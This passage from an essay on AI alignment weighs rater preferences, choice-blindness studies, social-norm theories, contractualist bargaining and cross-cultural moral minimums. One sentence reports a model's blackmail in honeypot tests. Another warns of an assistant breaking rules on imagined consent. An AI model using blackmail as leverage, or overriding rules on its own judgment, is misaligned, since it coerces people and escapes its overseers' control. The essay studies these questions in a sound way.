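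How often people report a swap also depends heavily on the set-up. Taya and colleagues and Grassi and colleagues both showed faces on a computer, but participants immediately reported 17% of the swaps in one experiment and 60% in the other. Wu's raters worked online and needed an approval rating of at least 95% to take part, which may have made them reluctant to complain. Nine of them who had not objected to any swap could describe the trick afterwards.

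If people stay silent because they are reluctant to speak up, they still know what they chose, but their explanations remain unreliable. In the first experiment, eight of the ten participants who never objected told Grassi and colleagues that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen even though they knew they had not chosen it. Such an explanation misleads a developer as badly as if the person had noticed nothing, but the remedy is simpler. The rating page could keep both replies in view, include a button for "this is not the one I chose", and assure raters that pressing it won't reduce their pay.

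### Choices are no safer than reasons

Developers would not solve this problem by ignoring reasons and relying on what people choose, because position influenced the shoppers' choices and their explanations only failed to mention it. A company that recorded only the choices would have concluded that customers prefer the stockings on the right. Survey researchers treat ratings as solid data, but when Hall and colleagues reversed people's ratings, many participants did not recognise that the ratings were no longer theirs.

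Choosing can also change what people prefer. Taya and colleagues asked participants to rate all the faces individually after the experiment. People normally rated the faces they had chosen much higher than those they had rejected, but the difference was only about half as large for swapped pairs. Two weeks later the effect had disappeared, at least among the 25 participants who answered again.

Choices have one advantage over stated reasons, since shuffling the answers cancels the effect of position. Invented reasons don't cancel out in the same way, because people tend to invent the same plausible ones. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) suggests that people who receive false feedback on a survey infer their reasons by interpreting their own answers. A rater who does this is guessing as an outside observer would, and a language model could make the same guess for less money.

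If people always made up their reasons, correcting a machine's guesses about their motives would not improve its predictions. But in experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, it did, so people evidently know something about their own motives that a language model cannot guess from their choices. These experiments are better evidence about the value of asking people why they chose than the studies that swapped photographs, because no participant was explaining a choice they had not made.

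### Reasons as justifications

A reason can be wrong about what caused a choice and still be useful for justifying it. Hall and colleagues connect their results to the theory of cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that reasoning is mainly a means of convincing other people. On that theory, people explain their choices mainly to persuade others, so we should expect them to be poor at reporting on their own minds.

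This suits the kind of alignment that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, in which everyone with a stake in a system negotiates the standards it should meet. Negotiators need to know which considerations people will defend in front of others and accept even when those considerations count against them. The cause of a particular choice matters much less. If a rater explains a choice by saying "the student would learn more" and later prefers a long answer that teaches nothing, others can point to her stated reason and ask her to reconsider. A shopper who says she picked the softest stockings is wrong about the pair in her hand, but she is probably right that she wants stockings to be soft, and a manufacturer could use that.

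This reply is harder to accept because some participants in the park argued well against their own opinions. If someone will justify either side with equal conviction, her justification shows little commitment to either. Hall and colleagues interpret the reversals more kindly, as a sign of healthy openness about questions too complex for extreme views. Even if they are right, a developer could not treat a single explanation as a record of what the person believes.

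Developers therefore have to find out whether people stand by their reasons. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) offers some indirect evidence that people return to their original views once they learn that their answers were altered. The researchers asked 88 participants to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, on a scale from 1 to 10, and then secretly moved three of the ratings by three points. Participants noticed the change in 40.5% of cases. Soon afterwards, the researchers told them that some ratings had been altered and asked for the original ones. In 84.5% of cases the answer was within a point of the real rating, and in only 9.5% was it within a point of the altered one. Participants who had missed a change remembered their ratings about as well as those who had noticed one.

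Sagana and colleagues worry that some participants may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings. That would be a flaw in a memory test, but it is not a problem here, because a matching fresh judgment is a good sign that the person stands by the rating. However, these participants were rating faces, not arguing about surveillance or cheating. Hall and colleagues suspect that some reversed opinions might have lasted if nobody had told participants about the trick, but they did not ask participants later which side they would defend.

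### Stating criteria before choosing

Wu recommends asking raters to commit to explicit criteria before they choose. A rater might write "the student should learn, and should gain no unfair advantage" before seeing the two replies, so she could not have made up these criteria to justify her choice.

Neither Wu nor the other choice blindness experiments described here tested the idea, but the indirect evidence is mildly encouraging. Participants in the 2005 experiment noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, and Grassi and colleagues found that confident choosers objected more often. DeepSeek-R1 rejected false claims about its choice far more reliably when its reasons were on record, and people could reread their own notes in the same way. But even if a written record helps someone notice a swap, it does not show that the criteria produced the choice.

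Writing down criteria in advance would not have prevented the stockings shoppers' mistake, since they could have listed "softness" and still found the right-hand pair the softest. Criteria determine which considerations count, but they don't ensure that a person applies them accurately. They can also leave out things a rater notices only when reading the replies, such as a hint in the student's message that the exam is an old one.

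Researchers could ask half of a group of raters to write their criteria before choosing from each pair, and the other half to give their reasons afterwards. Some weeks later, both halves would judge the same pairs again, in a different order, along with new ones. The criteria would be worth the extra time if the raters who wrote them chose more consistently and if the criteria predicted choices on the new pairs better than the reasons did.

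## Should AI follow social norms rather than individual preferences?

People are often wrong about why they chose something, but they usually know which rules others expect them to follow. A student may want the solutions to his take-home exam and still accept the rule against getting them. An assistant that aims to satisfy his wants would send the solutions, while one that follows the norm would not.

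### How a norm differs from a shared preference

Social norms differ from shared preferences. Most students may like revising late at night, but each would do so whatever the others did, and nobody would blame a student who revised at dawn. In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri analyses a norm as a rule that people prefer to follow only if they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't.

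Suppose that copying the solutions is worth 2 points to any student in a class of 100, and that each copier makes the class's grades less credible, which takes 0.03 points from every student. Each student then gains 1.97 points by copying, whatever the others do, but if all 100 copy, each ends up 1 point worse off than if nobody had (2 − 3 = −1).

With the norm added, each student loses 4 points by breaking the rule, through guilt or other people's disapproval, but only while he believes that most of the class follows it and expects him to. If he alone copies, he now ends up at −2.03, so he works unaided. If he comes to believe that most of the class copies, the 4-point loss disappears and he copies too. The same students, with the same attitudes, can therefore settle into either working unaided or copying. A developer who recorded their choices would learn which of these they were doing,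 but not that each student's choice depended on what he believed about the others.

### Behaviour as completing a pattern

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, try to explain behaviour without a utility function. They borrow an idea from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, that people act as if they had asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in that situation. They model the answer as pattern completion, in which the brain, like a language model, continues a sequence made up of memories and the present scene. A study assistant that worked this way would recognise a request for help with graded work and reply as study assistants normally do, perhaps by explaining the method.

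In this theory, a convention is behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. For example, suppose all of a person's memories of greetings were edited so that people said "duck duck duck" instead of "hello". If she would then greet people with "duck duck duck", saying "hello" was a convention.

Norms also need sanctions, which are signs of approval or disapproval. A person is sensitive to a sanction if

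P(a | o, m′) < P(a | o, m),

where a is an action, o is what she observes, m is her memory, and m′ is the same memory with someone's disapproval of a added to it. The disapproval need not have been aimed at her. A student who hears a lecturer criticise an app for handing out solutions learns something about the norm without having broken it. For Leibo and colleagues, behaviour is normative when people across a society, including strangers, conventionally encourage it or discourage the alternative. Each sanction then does two jobs, since it deters violations and sets a precedent for further sanctions.

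Some norms are written rules and others exist only in how people react, and the two can conflict. Leibo and colleagues describe a road where the speed limit is 65 miles an hour but everyone expects drivers to do 75. A university might forbid all help with exams while its staff and students tolerate a friend explaining what a question means. Norms also depend on the setting. The same language model could run a technical support app and a comedy-writing app, and a joke that suits the comedy app would be out of place in the support app.

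The theory treats preferences as a product of social life. Someone who remembers many happy hours of listening to Mongolian folk music concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it, and chooses it again. Leibo and colleagues doubt that all the influences on a person's choices can be measured on one scale. For example, a person may belong both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club with strong views on whether smoky whiskies are better, a question on which the first group has no view. She follows each group's norms in its own setting.

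Leibo and colleagues concede that theories based on reward can fit the same facts, and claim only that theirs is simpler, because nobody has to specify a reward function. The gain in simplicity is smaller than it looks, since the pattern-completing network has to contain whatever the reward function would have described. But developers already have such networks. A language model can distinguish a stray phone, which probably belongs to someone, from a sweet wrapper, which probably doesn't. Safety researchers in 2016 expected this distinction to be hard to specify for a cleaning robot.

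### Standards for a role

Which norms an AI system should follow is a separate question from how norms work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the standards that suit the system's role. For a self-driving car, these include the rules of the road. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant. In their sketch, such an assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting hold in another. When her options are hard to compare, it informs her and lets her choose. It puts her values ahead of her passing requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others on her behalf.

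Preferences still matter, because an assistant can't help a person without some idea of what she wants. The standard determines how the assistant uses that knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reinforcement learning from human feedback already works this way, since raters who judge replies for harmlessness apply a standard.

The standard can depart from what most people want. Suppose most of a company's users say they would enjoy an assistant that could generate copyrighted short stories. Counting their answers favours building it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle that people owe one another rules that nobody could reasonably reject. They add that everyone might favour the veto after understanding its benefits and drawbacks.

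Supporters of norms also make practical arguments. People with different values can agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of every outcome, and a system can follow a limited set of rules with far less computation than it would need to infer everyone's preferences. Companies and governments are also more likely to accept rules that benefit them all than to build a machine that serves humanity impartially at their own expense.

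### Agreements that nobody has negotiated

People cannot meet to discuss every request to a chatbot, so Levine, Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach. They use "contractualism" to mean the view that agents with different values can work out what to do by modelling the agreement they would reach under ideal conditions. Everyone who joins such an agreement expects to do better than under their best alternative, and nobody joins because of deception or force.

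One way to make this exact is the Nash bargaining solution, the arrangement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. The following gains are invented.

| Arrangement | Student's gain | University's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded exam: send the solutions | 9 | −2 | 7 | No agreement |
| Graded exam: explain the method | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Practice sheet: send the solutions | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
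| Practice sheet: explain the method | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

An assistant that maximized the sum of everyone's gains would send the solutions to a graded exam, but one that followed the agreement people would reach by bargaining would not, because the university would be better off with no agreement than with one that allowed this.

Numbers are rarely available in real cases, so Levine and colleagues describe substitutes that need less computation, modelled on how people seem to reason. In virtual bargaining, the system simulates what each affected person would bring to a negotiation. In universalisation, it imagines everyone acting as if a rule existed, or as if it did not, and compares the results. The substitute that needs the least computation is to apply an existing rule, which they regard as the stored result of earlier bargains.

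Universalisation easily supports the rule against copying in the class of 100, because one copier does almost no harm but everyone ends up at −1 if everyone copies. The method ignores how many students really copy, whereas students who meet Bicchieri's conditions stop complying once they think most others have stopped. But its answer depends on how someone describes the act. Letting everyone see the solutions to last year's exam is a harmless policy, but it no longer sounds harmless if the description leaves out "to last year's exam".

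To choose between these methods, the system maximises the expected value of

(product of gains) − (cost of the method).

Suppose that applying the rule "explain the method" lowers the payoff by 0.1, while simulating a bargain, which includes finding out whether the exam counts, lowers it by 0.5. For a graded exam, the rule is worth 8 − 0.1 = 7.9 and the simulation 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. For a practice sheet, the rule is still worth 7.9, but the simulation leads to the better arrangement and is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. An assistant that can't tell whether it has been given a graded exam or a practice sheet should simulate if it thinks the chance of a practice sheet is above 40%.

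The formula has a technical weakness because its threshold for simulating depends on the units used to measure gains. Measuring the student's gains in units half the size doubles every product. This doesn't change which arrangement is best, but it lowers the threshold from 40% to 20%. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way of making their idea precise, and much of the work of measuring costs and accuracy remains.

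### What developers would record

Each proposal calls for different data.

| Approach | What a developer would record | Entry for the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Which reply raters chose | Most raters preferred the method to the solutions |
| Appropriateness | The setting, the role, the act and people's reactions to it | A study assistant sent solutions to a graded exam, and teachers and students disapproved |
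| Role standards | The role, its standard, and who agreed to it | Study assistants do not write graded work, as students and staff agreed |
| Contractualism | The rule, whom it affects, their interests, and examples of the reasoning | The rule protects trust in grades, and neither the student nor the university would apply it to practice sheets |

For the contractualist row, Levine and colleagues suggest collecting reasoning from professional philosophers and from negotiations led by trained mediators, and taking rules from democratic bodies and local communities.

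Data about norms can also leave out people's second and third choices, which a ranking records. Leibo and colleagues point out that people tend to say "this is how we do it here" and seldom mention their other choices. Suppose half the people on a campus think the assistant should send the solutions, half think it should refuse, and everyone's second choice is explaining the method. A system that learned from their remarks would encounter only the two extremes. Full rankings would reveal the compromise, much as adding refusals to the comparisons did when raters' choices worked like a Borda count.

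### Can language models judge what is appropriate?

*Beyond Preferences* cited studies from 2022 and 2023 in which strong language models struggled to reproduce human judgments on subtle normative questions. Models now do well on questions about everyday norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared each participant's average error with a model's error on the same scenarios, and the models beat nearly all the individuals. Some of that gap reflects disagreement more than ignorance, because a person with an unusual view of what is appropriate counts as making an error. The result still suggests that a developer could get a good first estimate of many everyday norms from a model, without a new survey.

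People may apply different norms to machines than to other people. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with a passive recipient. Participants rated how socially appropriate each of 11 splits would be if made by a person or by a language model acting for a person. Across all the splits, ratings were lower for the model (z = −10.37, p < .001). The average rating was 0.21 lower for giving away 4 units and 0.20 lower for giving away 5, but the 0.06 gap for giving away 8 could easily be chance. So an assistant that followed a human norm exactly might still meet with less approval than a person would. In terms of the pattern-completion theory, the question "what does a person such as I do?" has no settled answer yet for an AI system.

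Levine and colleagues tested whether models could tell when to set a rule aside. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. In 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a bargain lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, only breaking a common rule benefits everyone. When told to apply rules, the four models tested used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a bargain, they were nearly perfect on both but used the most tokens. When told to pick a method to suit the case, they came close to that accuracy with fewer tokens, and the smallest model, o4-mini, gained most from this instruction.

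The researchers set the correct answers using the same bargaining ideal that the winning prompt described. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can carry out this reasoning, but not that it leads to the right answer. The file's real owner might object to anyone opening it, however much the project gained.

A model can also judge a norm correctly and still break it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in Anthropic's honeypot tests probably didn't come from a failure to predict how people regard blackmail. The experiments on everyday norms, the dictator game and simulated bargains did not test what an AI system does when following a norm would put it at a disadvantage.

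### Norms that are unjust, arbitrary or missing

Many norms should not be followed. Leibo and colleagues say that "appropriate" doesn't mean "morally good", and that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research on a milder example, tasks that somebody has to do but that bring little reward. Women volunteer for these tasks more often than men, are asked to do them more often, and accept more often when asked. An AI system that learned from this pattern how to assign work would keep giving such tasks to women.

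Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that people could justify to everyone affected, not whatever norms already exist. But an agreement can preserve earlier inequalities. Suppose two people divide 10 points and would get 6 and 0 if they failed to agree. The Nash solution maximises (x − 6)(10 − x), where x is the first person's share, and gives them 8 and 2. If both had started from 0, each would have got 5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore require a fair starting position, or terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Deciding what is fair or reasonable requires a view about justice that the bargain cannot provide, although people who rank outcomes differently may still agree that a particular starting point is unfair.

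Other norms have no justification beyond custom. Leibo and colleagues mention religious dissenters who accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. Arbitrary norms can matter even when outsiders see nothing at stake. They can show who belongs to a group, and some, like driving on the right, work only because everyone follows the same one. An AI system therefore has good reason to respect them, but they will help it little in new cases because they rest only on precedent.

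New technology creates many such gaps, and people may disagree about how to fill them. For example, one university may welcome AI help with essays while another treats it as cheating. Leibo and colleagues would give communities separate systems with their own standards, though they admit that some people will be outraged that the other systems exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think disagreement does little harm when a system hardly affects outsiders, since each group can use its own. When a system does affect outsiders, they hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards, and otherwise propose norms that people would hypothetically accept. But a simulated agreement doesn't bind anyone, and it reflects only what the simulation's builder thinks people want.

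### Could norm-following AI stop norms from changing?

Norms change when enough people break them, so AI systems that always comply could slow that change. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations tend to maintain their norms and that newcomers adopt them. They cite an experiment in which a minority that kept to a different convention won over the whole group once it made up about 25% of the group. If the same threshold applied to a group of 60 people and 40 AI assistants that always followed the established convention, 25 of the 60 people would have to dissent, which is 42% of them instead of 25%.

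This calculation is speculative, and dissent is not the only way that norms change. Researchers compared American states that legalised same-sex marriage at different times and found that legalisation itself changed attitudes. An AI system that obeys the law would not block this kind of change and might spread it faster. Leibo and colleagues would also let users approve or disapprove of what AI systems do, so that the systems change as people's reactions change.

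Levine and colleagues propose a different safeguard in which rules stay connected to the reasoning behind them. In their example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone in earshot of a New Year's Eve party has been invited and agrees to a late night. A system that understood the ban's purpose could allow an exception. When circumstances change more permanently, the system could simulate a new agreement, or ask people, and replace the rule. The party is a favourable case because the neighbours actually consented. An assistant that only imagines people's consent could justify breaking any rule it finds inconvenient, so asking them seems better whenever possible.

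An assistant can also comply with a norm without defending it. It could decline to write a student's answers to a graded exam and still help him draft a petition against the university's rules on AI. People would still decide whether to change the rules, and the assistant would make it easier for them to argue for a change.

### Do norms matter only because people care about them?

Defenders of preferences can accept most of this. On their view, the exam rule matters because students want grades that employers trust and teachers want students to learn, and a rule that nobody cared about would give an AI system no reason to follow it. A student's utility function can include the 4 points he loses by breaking the rule. Utility functions can also give weight to other people's utilities or to social norms.

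Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such functions as a partial solution. The functions can represent a feminist's wish to uphold a norm of equality, which is part of what she cares about. But they represent the effects of an oppressive norm just as faithfully, and provide no way to ask whether a norm ought to be influencing someone. Leibo and colleagues object more fundamentally that social practices shape people's attitudes, rather than the reverse. They quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. Yet how people came to hold an attitude doesn't settle why it matters. Students may value honest exams only because they grew up with them, but the fact that they value them could still be the only reason the rule matters today.

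Suppose every student in a seminar privately thinks that a ban on discussing practice sheets is pointless, but each believes that the others support it and would disapprove of anyone who broke it. The ban can still meet all of Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm, because they concern what people believe about one another. An AI system that copied prevailing behaviour would uphold the ban. A preference theorist would ask the students in private and drop it, and a contractualist would drop it too, because the students would all agree to do so if they knew what the others thought. This example favours the preference theorist over anyone who thinks existing norms have authority of their own.

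A contractualist can agree that norms matter because people care about them, so that point does not count against contractualism. Levine and colleagues define mutual benefit by people's preferences or welfare, while allowing for other definitions. In the copyright example, both users and writers have preferences, and the disagreement is over how to combine them. If a developer adds them up, enough users with a mild wish for free stories can outweigh a few writers who would lose their income, but if the developer needs both groups to agree, the writers can refuse.

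## Is a thin moral minimum enough for AI used across many cultures?

People who agree about exam rules may still disagree about religion, family duties or how bluntly to tell the truth. A company that offers one assistant worldwide has to decide which norms the assistant should follow everywhere. One proposal is to build in only the few demands that nearly all societies make, such as bans on murder and torture, and let local people settle the rest. The political theorist Michael Walzer calls these demands thin, meaning that they are shared across societies. A preference is thin in a different sense, because it contains no reasons.

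### Walzer's minimum

Walzer thinks outsiders easily understood the Prague marchers of 1989, who carried signs saying "Truth" and "Justice", partly because the marchers weren't defending a theory of truth or a programme of taxation, and would have disagreed about both. People abroad who remembered tyranny, or had heard stories about it, could share the marchers' demands without settling such questions.

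In *Thick and Thin*, Walzer argues that every society's morality is thick from the beginning, and that the moral minimum consists of features that recur in many of these moralities. This replaces his earlier view that morality starts from a common core, which different cultures then elaborate. He expects a list of the recurring features to contain mostly prohibitions, "rules against murder, deceit, torture, oppression, and tyranny".

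On this account, the minimum is only where separate moralities overlap, so a developer can't build it in and derive the rest, as they could try to do if all moralities had grown from one core. The minimum implies nothing about how to run a health service or bring up a child. Walzer himself thinks that once a society respects the minimum, "the rest is free".

No one can state the minimum in neutral terms, either. Americans and Europeans will probably express it in the language of rights, which belongs to their own thick morality, though Walzer assumes others can translate it. He compares the hope for a neutral moral language to Esperanto, which was meant for everyone but is much closer to European languages than to any others.

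Some philosophers look for neutrality in procedures instead. In Jürgen Habermas's theory, people everywhere could share rules for arguing as free and equal speakers and use them to reach different conclusions. Walzer objects that such rules demand much more than a minimum, because they amount to a radical form of democracy. The objection also applies to AI developers who hope to stay neutral by consulting the public, because people who think elders or scholars should settle moral questions would not see a vote on an AI's principles as neutral.

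### Agreement for different reasons

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, is more hopeful about global principles. He prefers to base them on what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. One person may oppose torture because she thinks human life is sacred, and another because he thinks banning it reduces suffering. Gabriel argues that developers should not look for the true moral theory and build it into machines, because even if they found it, they could not expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reason, so they would be imposing it on people who disagreed.

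Each society could instead align its AI systems with its own principles of justice. Gabriel thinks this approach has three limits. Oppressive practices have wide support in some societies, and an AI system should not serve such practices just because they are popular. Decent societies also come into conflict over their different moral views. And advanced AI may be hard to divide by country, just as the internet has been hard to divide despite governments' efforts to shape it locally.

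Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus is human rights, which scholars have defended from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. He distinguishes rights not to suffer harm from rights to receive goods such as health care. Most people endorse the first kind, but they don't determine which goals a designer should pursue. The second kind would give more guidance but has much less support in practice. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone still has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

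Published codes of AI ethics suggest that agreement can be superficial. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 codes, which found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. It also found that the codes differed substantially on what these principles mean, why they matter and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented. Gabriel concluded that it might be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. *Collective alignment* and other later surveys of the public, discussed below, address the large role of companies in writing the codes but do less about the vagueness of the principles.

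### A minimum with local layers

Developers can combine a fixed minimum with rules that vary from place to place. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does this for products such as ChatGPT. Adapting a product to a country may never override principles above the "guideline" level, which covers the defaults that are easiest to change. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a trial version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods.

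The rule has an exception for legal compliance, so a local law might change the higher principles even though local customs cannot. If a government banned discussion of a minority religion, the protection could fail where people most needed it. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially when they could affect fundamental human rights. This would let outsiders criticise such a change but would not restore the protection.

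Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, question whether there is a single ethics for AI systems to learn. They reject the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from coercion would eventually agree on one ethics, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They find this idea in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, because geometries without that postulate are just as consistent and describe some surfaces better.

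They would treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together anyway. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together even when its members don't share values, just as members of opposing parties can pass laws together. They propose giving AI systems more information about the setting they are used in, letting communities shape the norms of the systems they use, updating those norms through continual feedback, and dividing authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

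Their evidence is that many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. This does not refute the axiom, which concerns ideal conditions that nobody can create. But an assistant works in ordinary conditions, so a developer has good reason to plan for lasting disagreement whether or not the axiom is true. Gabriel also plans for it, since an overlapping consensus presupposes that people will keep disagreeing about most things.

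The two positions also lead to similar designs. Leibo and colleagues want the company that provides the base model to maintain "fundamental safety guardrails" while other developers adapt it to particular settings. They accept that people widely condemn war crimes, but describe these condemnations as principles people defend for practical purposes rather than timeless truths. Their disagreement with Gabriel is therefore less about whether there should be a minimum than about how confidently anyone should extend it.

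A simple moral minimum can become controversial once someone applies it. Nearly everyone wants to prevent human extinction, but a concrete plan to prevent it requires deciding which burdens are acceptable now and who should bear them, and people with different values will disagree about that.

### One request, several layers

Suppose a woman has just won a promotion in another city, and her mother has had a fall and can no longer live alone. She asks an assistant whether she should turn down the promotion and take her mother in, or find a care home. The table shows what each layer of rules could contribute to the answer.

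| Layer | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on cruelty, deceit and coercion | She must not leave her mother without care or trick her into a care home | Which kind of care to choose |
| Rights to goods such as health care and shelter | Her mother is entitled to care | Who should provide it and who should pay |
| National law and services | What she legally owes her mother and what help the state offers | What she should do beyond that |
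| Community norms | Whether her neighbours would regard a care home as abandonment | Whether their view should decide the matter |
| The family | What her mother wants and what the job means to the daughter | How to weigh the two |

The moral minimum rules out a few terrible answers, but it doesn't determine which of the two she is considering is better. Even applying the ban on cruelty requires local knowledge, because people disagree about whether placing a parent in a good care home is cruel.

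The assistant still has to reply, and it could list her options without comment, the kind of bland default that Leibo and colleagues expect from a system designed to suit every setting. If it tells her she can't look after others until she looks after herself, it is relying on a particular view of family duty. A developer who specifies only the minimum therefore leaves much of the advice to whatever views the model absorbed in training.

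A system with access to local norms could tell her how people around her usually handle the decision and which services are available. It could also help her work out what to say to her mother. That is more useful than a list if the system has the norms right and she wants to live by them.

### How far do people in different countries agree?

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, and explained their rankings. A language model then ranked the same replies by applying the company's Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy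 theories.

This is some evidence for a shared core in how people want an assistant to behave, but the 80% figure is a poor measure of agreement between countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. If they agreed with the model 95% of the time and everyone else averaged 72.5%, the overall figure would still be 80%. All participants could read English, so the sample excluded many of the people most likely to disagree. The model that did the ranking had also learned from human preference data, which may partly explain why it matched the participants. OpenAI acknowledges these limits of its sample and ranking model, and adds that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone".

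People in different countries can also react similarly to a change but start from different baselines. *CompanionSim* (2026) tested how people in four countries rate AI systems that act like companions. The effect of companionship behaviour on ratings did not differ significantly between countries, but baseline ratings differed substantially and were highest in Nigeria. Suppose that acting like a companion raised an assistant's score for seeming human by one point everywhere, from 3 to 4 in one country and from 5 to 6 in another. The claim that such behaviour makes an assistant seem more human would hold in both countries, but an assistant that acted this way would meet a rule to keep the score below 5 only in the first.

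*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that humanlike design had different effects on trust and engagement around the world. One of its studies surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries, with 200 from the United States and 100 from each of the others. A result of 50% among 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a survey of this size can detect only large differences between countries. The researchers had planned to include China but could not, because people there had no access to the AI model.

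None of these studies covered care for parents, religious duty or other matters outside the minimum. They mostly measured how people want a chatbot to talk. Agreement on that is useful to a developer, but it does not show that people agree about how to live.

### Can a model speak for a culture?

A developer might fill the local layers by asking a language model what people in each place think, but it is hard to tell whether the answers are accurate or stereotyped. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a 2025 paper by Khan and colleagues on survey tests of how well models represent cultures. These tests assume that a model's answers stay the same when the question format changes, that its agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it answer as a member of that culture. According to Li, none of these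 assumptions held, and the test's design sometimes created the apparent alignment.

If a survey's format can make a model appear to represent Egyptian views accurately, it can also make a model appear biased towards American ones, which weakens both kinds of claim. Newer models may give steadier answers, but testing this would require varying the questions. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) cites other research finding that the morality in multilingual models does not reflect differences between cultures, and that the languages and cultures with the most training data dominate it.

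Even an accurate model can mislead. Suppose that 60% of people in a country think a grown child should take in a frail parent. A model that always answers "yes" when speaking for someone from that country turns the majority view into a stereotype. One that answers "yes" 60% of the time represents the country correctly, but it will match a randomly chosen resident only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The second model would be useful to someone designing a survey, but neither is a substitute for asking the woman with the frail mother what she thinks.

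### Does the minimum belong to one culture?

Leibo and colleagues argue that attempts to encode thin principles always bring in assumptions from some thick morality. Their earlier theory of appropriateness suggests why designers may not notice. According to this theory, people feel violations of rules particular to their own society as strongly as violations of rules that everyone shares, so designers cannot tell the two kinds of rule apart by how strongly they feel about them. If that is right, engineers who rely on their consciences will include some of their own society's rules in the moral minimum.

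The objection is a good reason to check the list with people elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a shared list is impossible. A principle can come from one culture and still be acceptable in others, as the different traditions of support for human rights suggest. Gabriel's demanding test for shared principles requires that people from many cultures help find them, that they give concrete guidance, and that people still endorse them after seeing them in practice. The surveys of chatbot behaviour do not meet this test, since they collected reactions to sample replies and not to principles already in use.

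A list of shared principles may also omit what matters to minorities. The essay *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* criticizes the public consultation on an AI constitution for this, because a search for common ground removes contentious principles, however important they are to the people who hold them. A layered design can restore some of these principles in the minority's own systems. A community that avoids certain foods, for instance, can have an assistant that leaves them out of its recipes. This doesn't work for principles that protect someone from other people. If someone wants to ask an assistant about leaving the majority's religion, a principle that protects her has to apply to the system the majority uses, and the majority may reject that principle.

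### When local norms harm members

Suppose the woman's community expects daughters, but never sons, to give up work to care for parents. Her brother lives nearby and has no job. An assistant that applied local norms would tell her to stay.

Walzer says that his universalism prohibits brutal repression of minorities and majorities alike, and Kelly (2001), in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, credits him with using human rights to limit what a society may treat as just. This minimum would clearly condemn the family if they locked the daughter in the house, but nobody has threatened her. Walzer also prohibits oppression, but a feminist critic and a traditional neighbour who both accept that prohibition would still disagree about whether the expectation counts as oppression.

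The approach of Leibo and colleagues has more trouble here because it mainly aims to keep conflict from getting out of control. They count coercion and the self-interest of powerful people among the things that can keep a society stable. A community in which daughters quietly comply may be very stable, so a concern for stability gives an assistant little reason to mention the brother. They respond to the charge of relativism by arguing that people can study and improve how groups manage conflict, whatever norms each group has. This answers the objection that they have no standards, but it offers little to someone who loses out without any conflict.

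A developer could add a rule that assistants always tell people about their legal options and about other ways of living, even when a community asks them not to. The daughter would then learn that her brother could share the care, and she could still decide to stay. This rule goes beyond Walzer's minimum because it lets individual choice override a community's wishes, and some communities would object to it for that reason. It still seems worth adding, since learning about an alternative usually harms the community less than never hearing about it harms the member. But that is a judgment about the value of choice, and defenders of the rule should present it as one.

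### Who belongs to which community?

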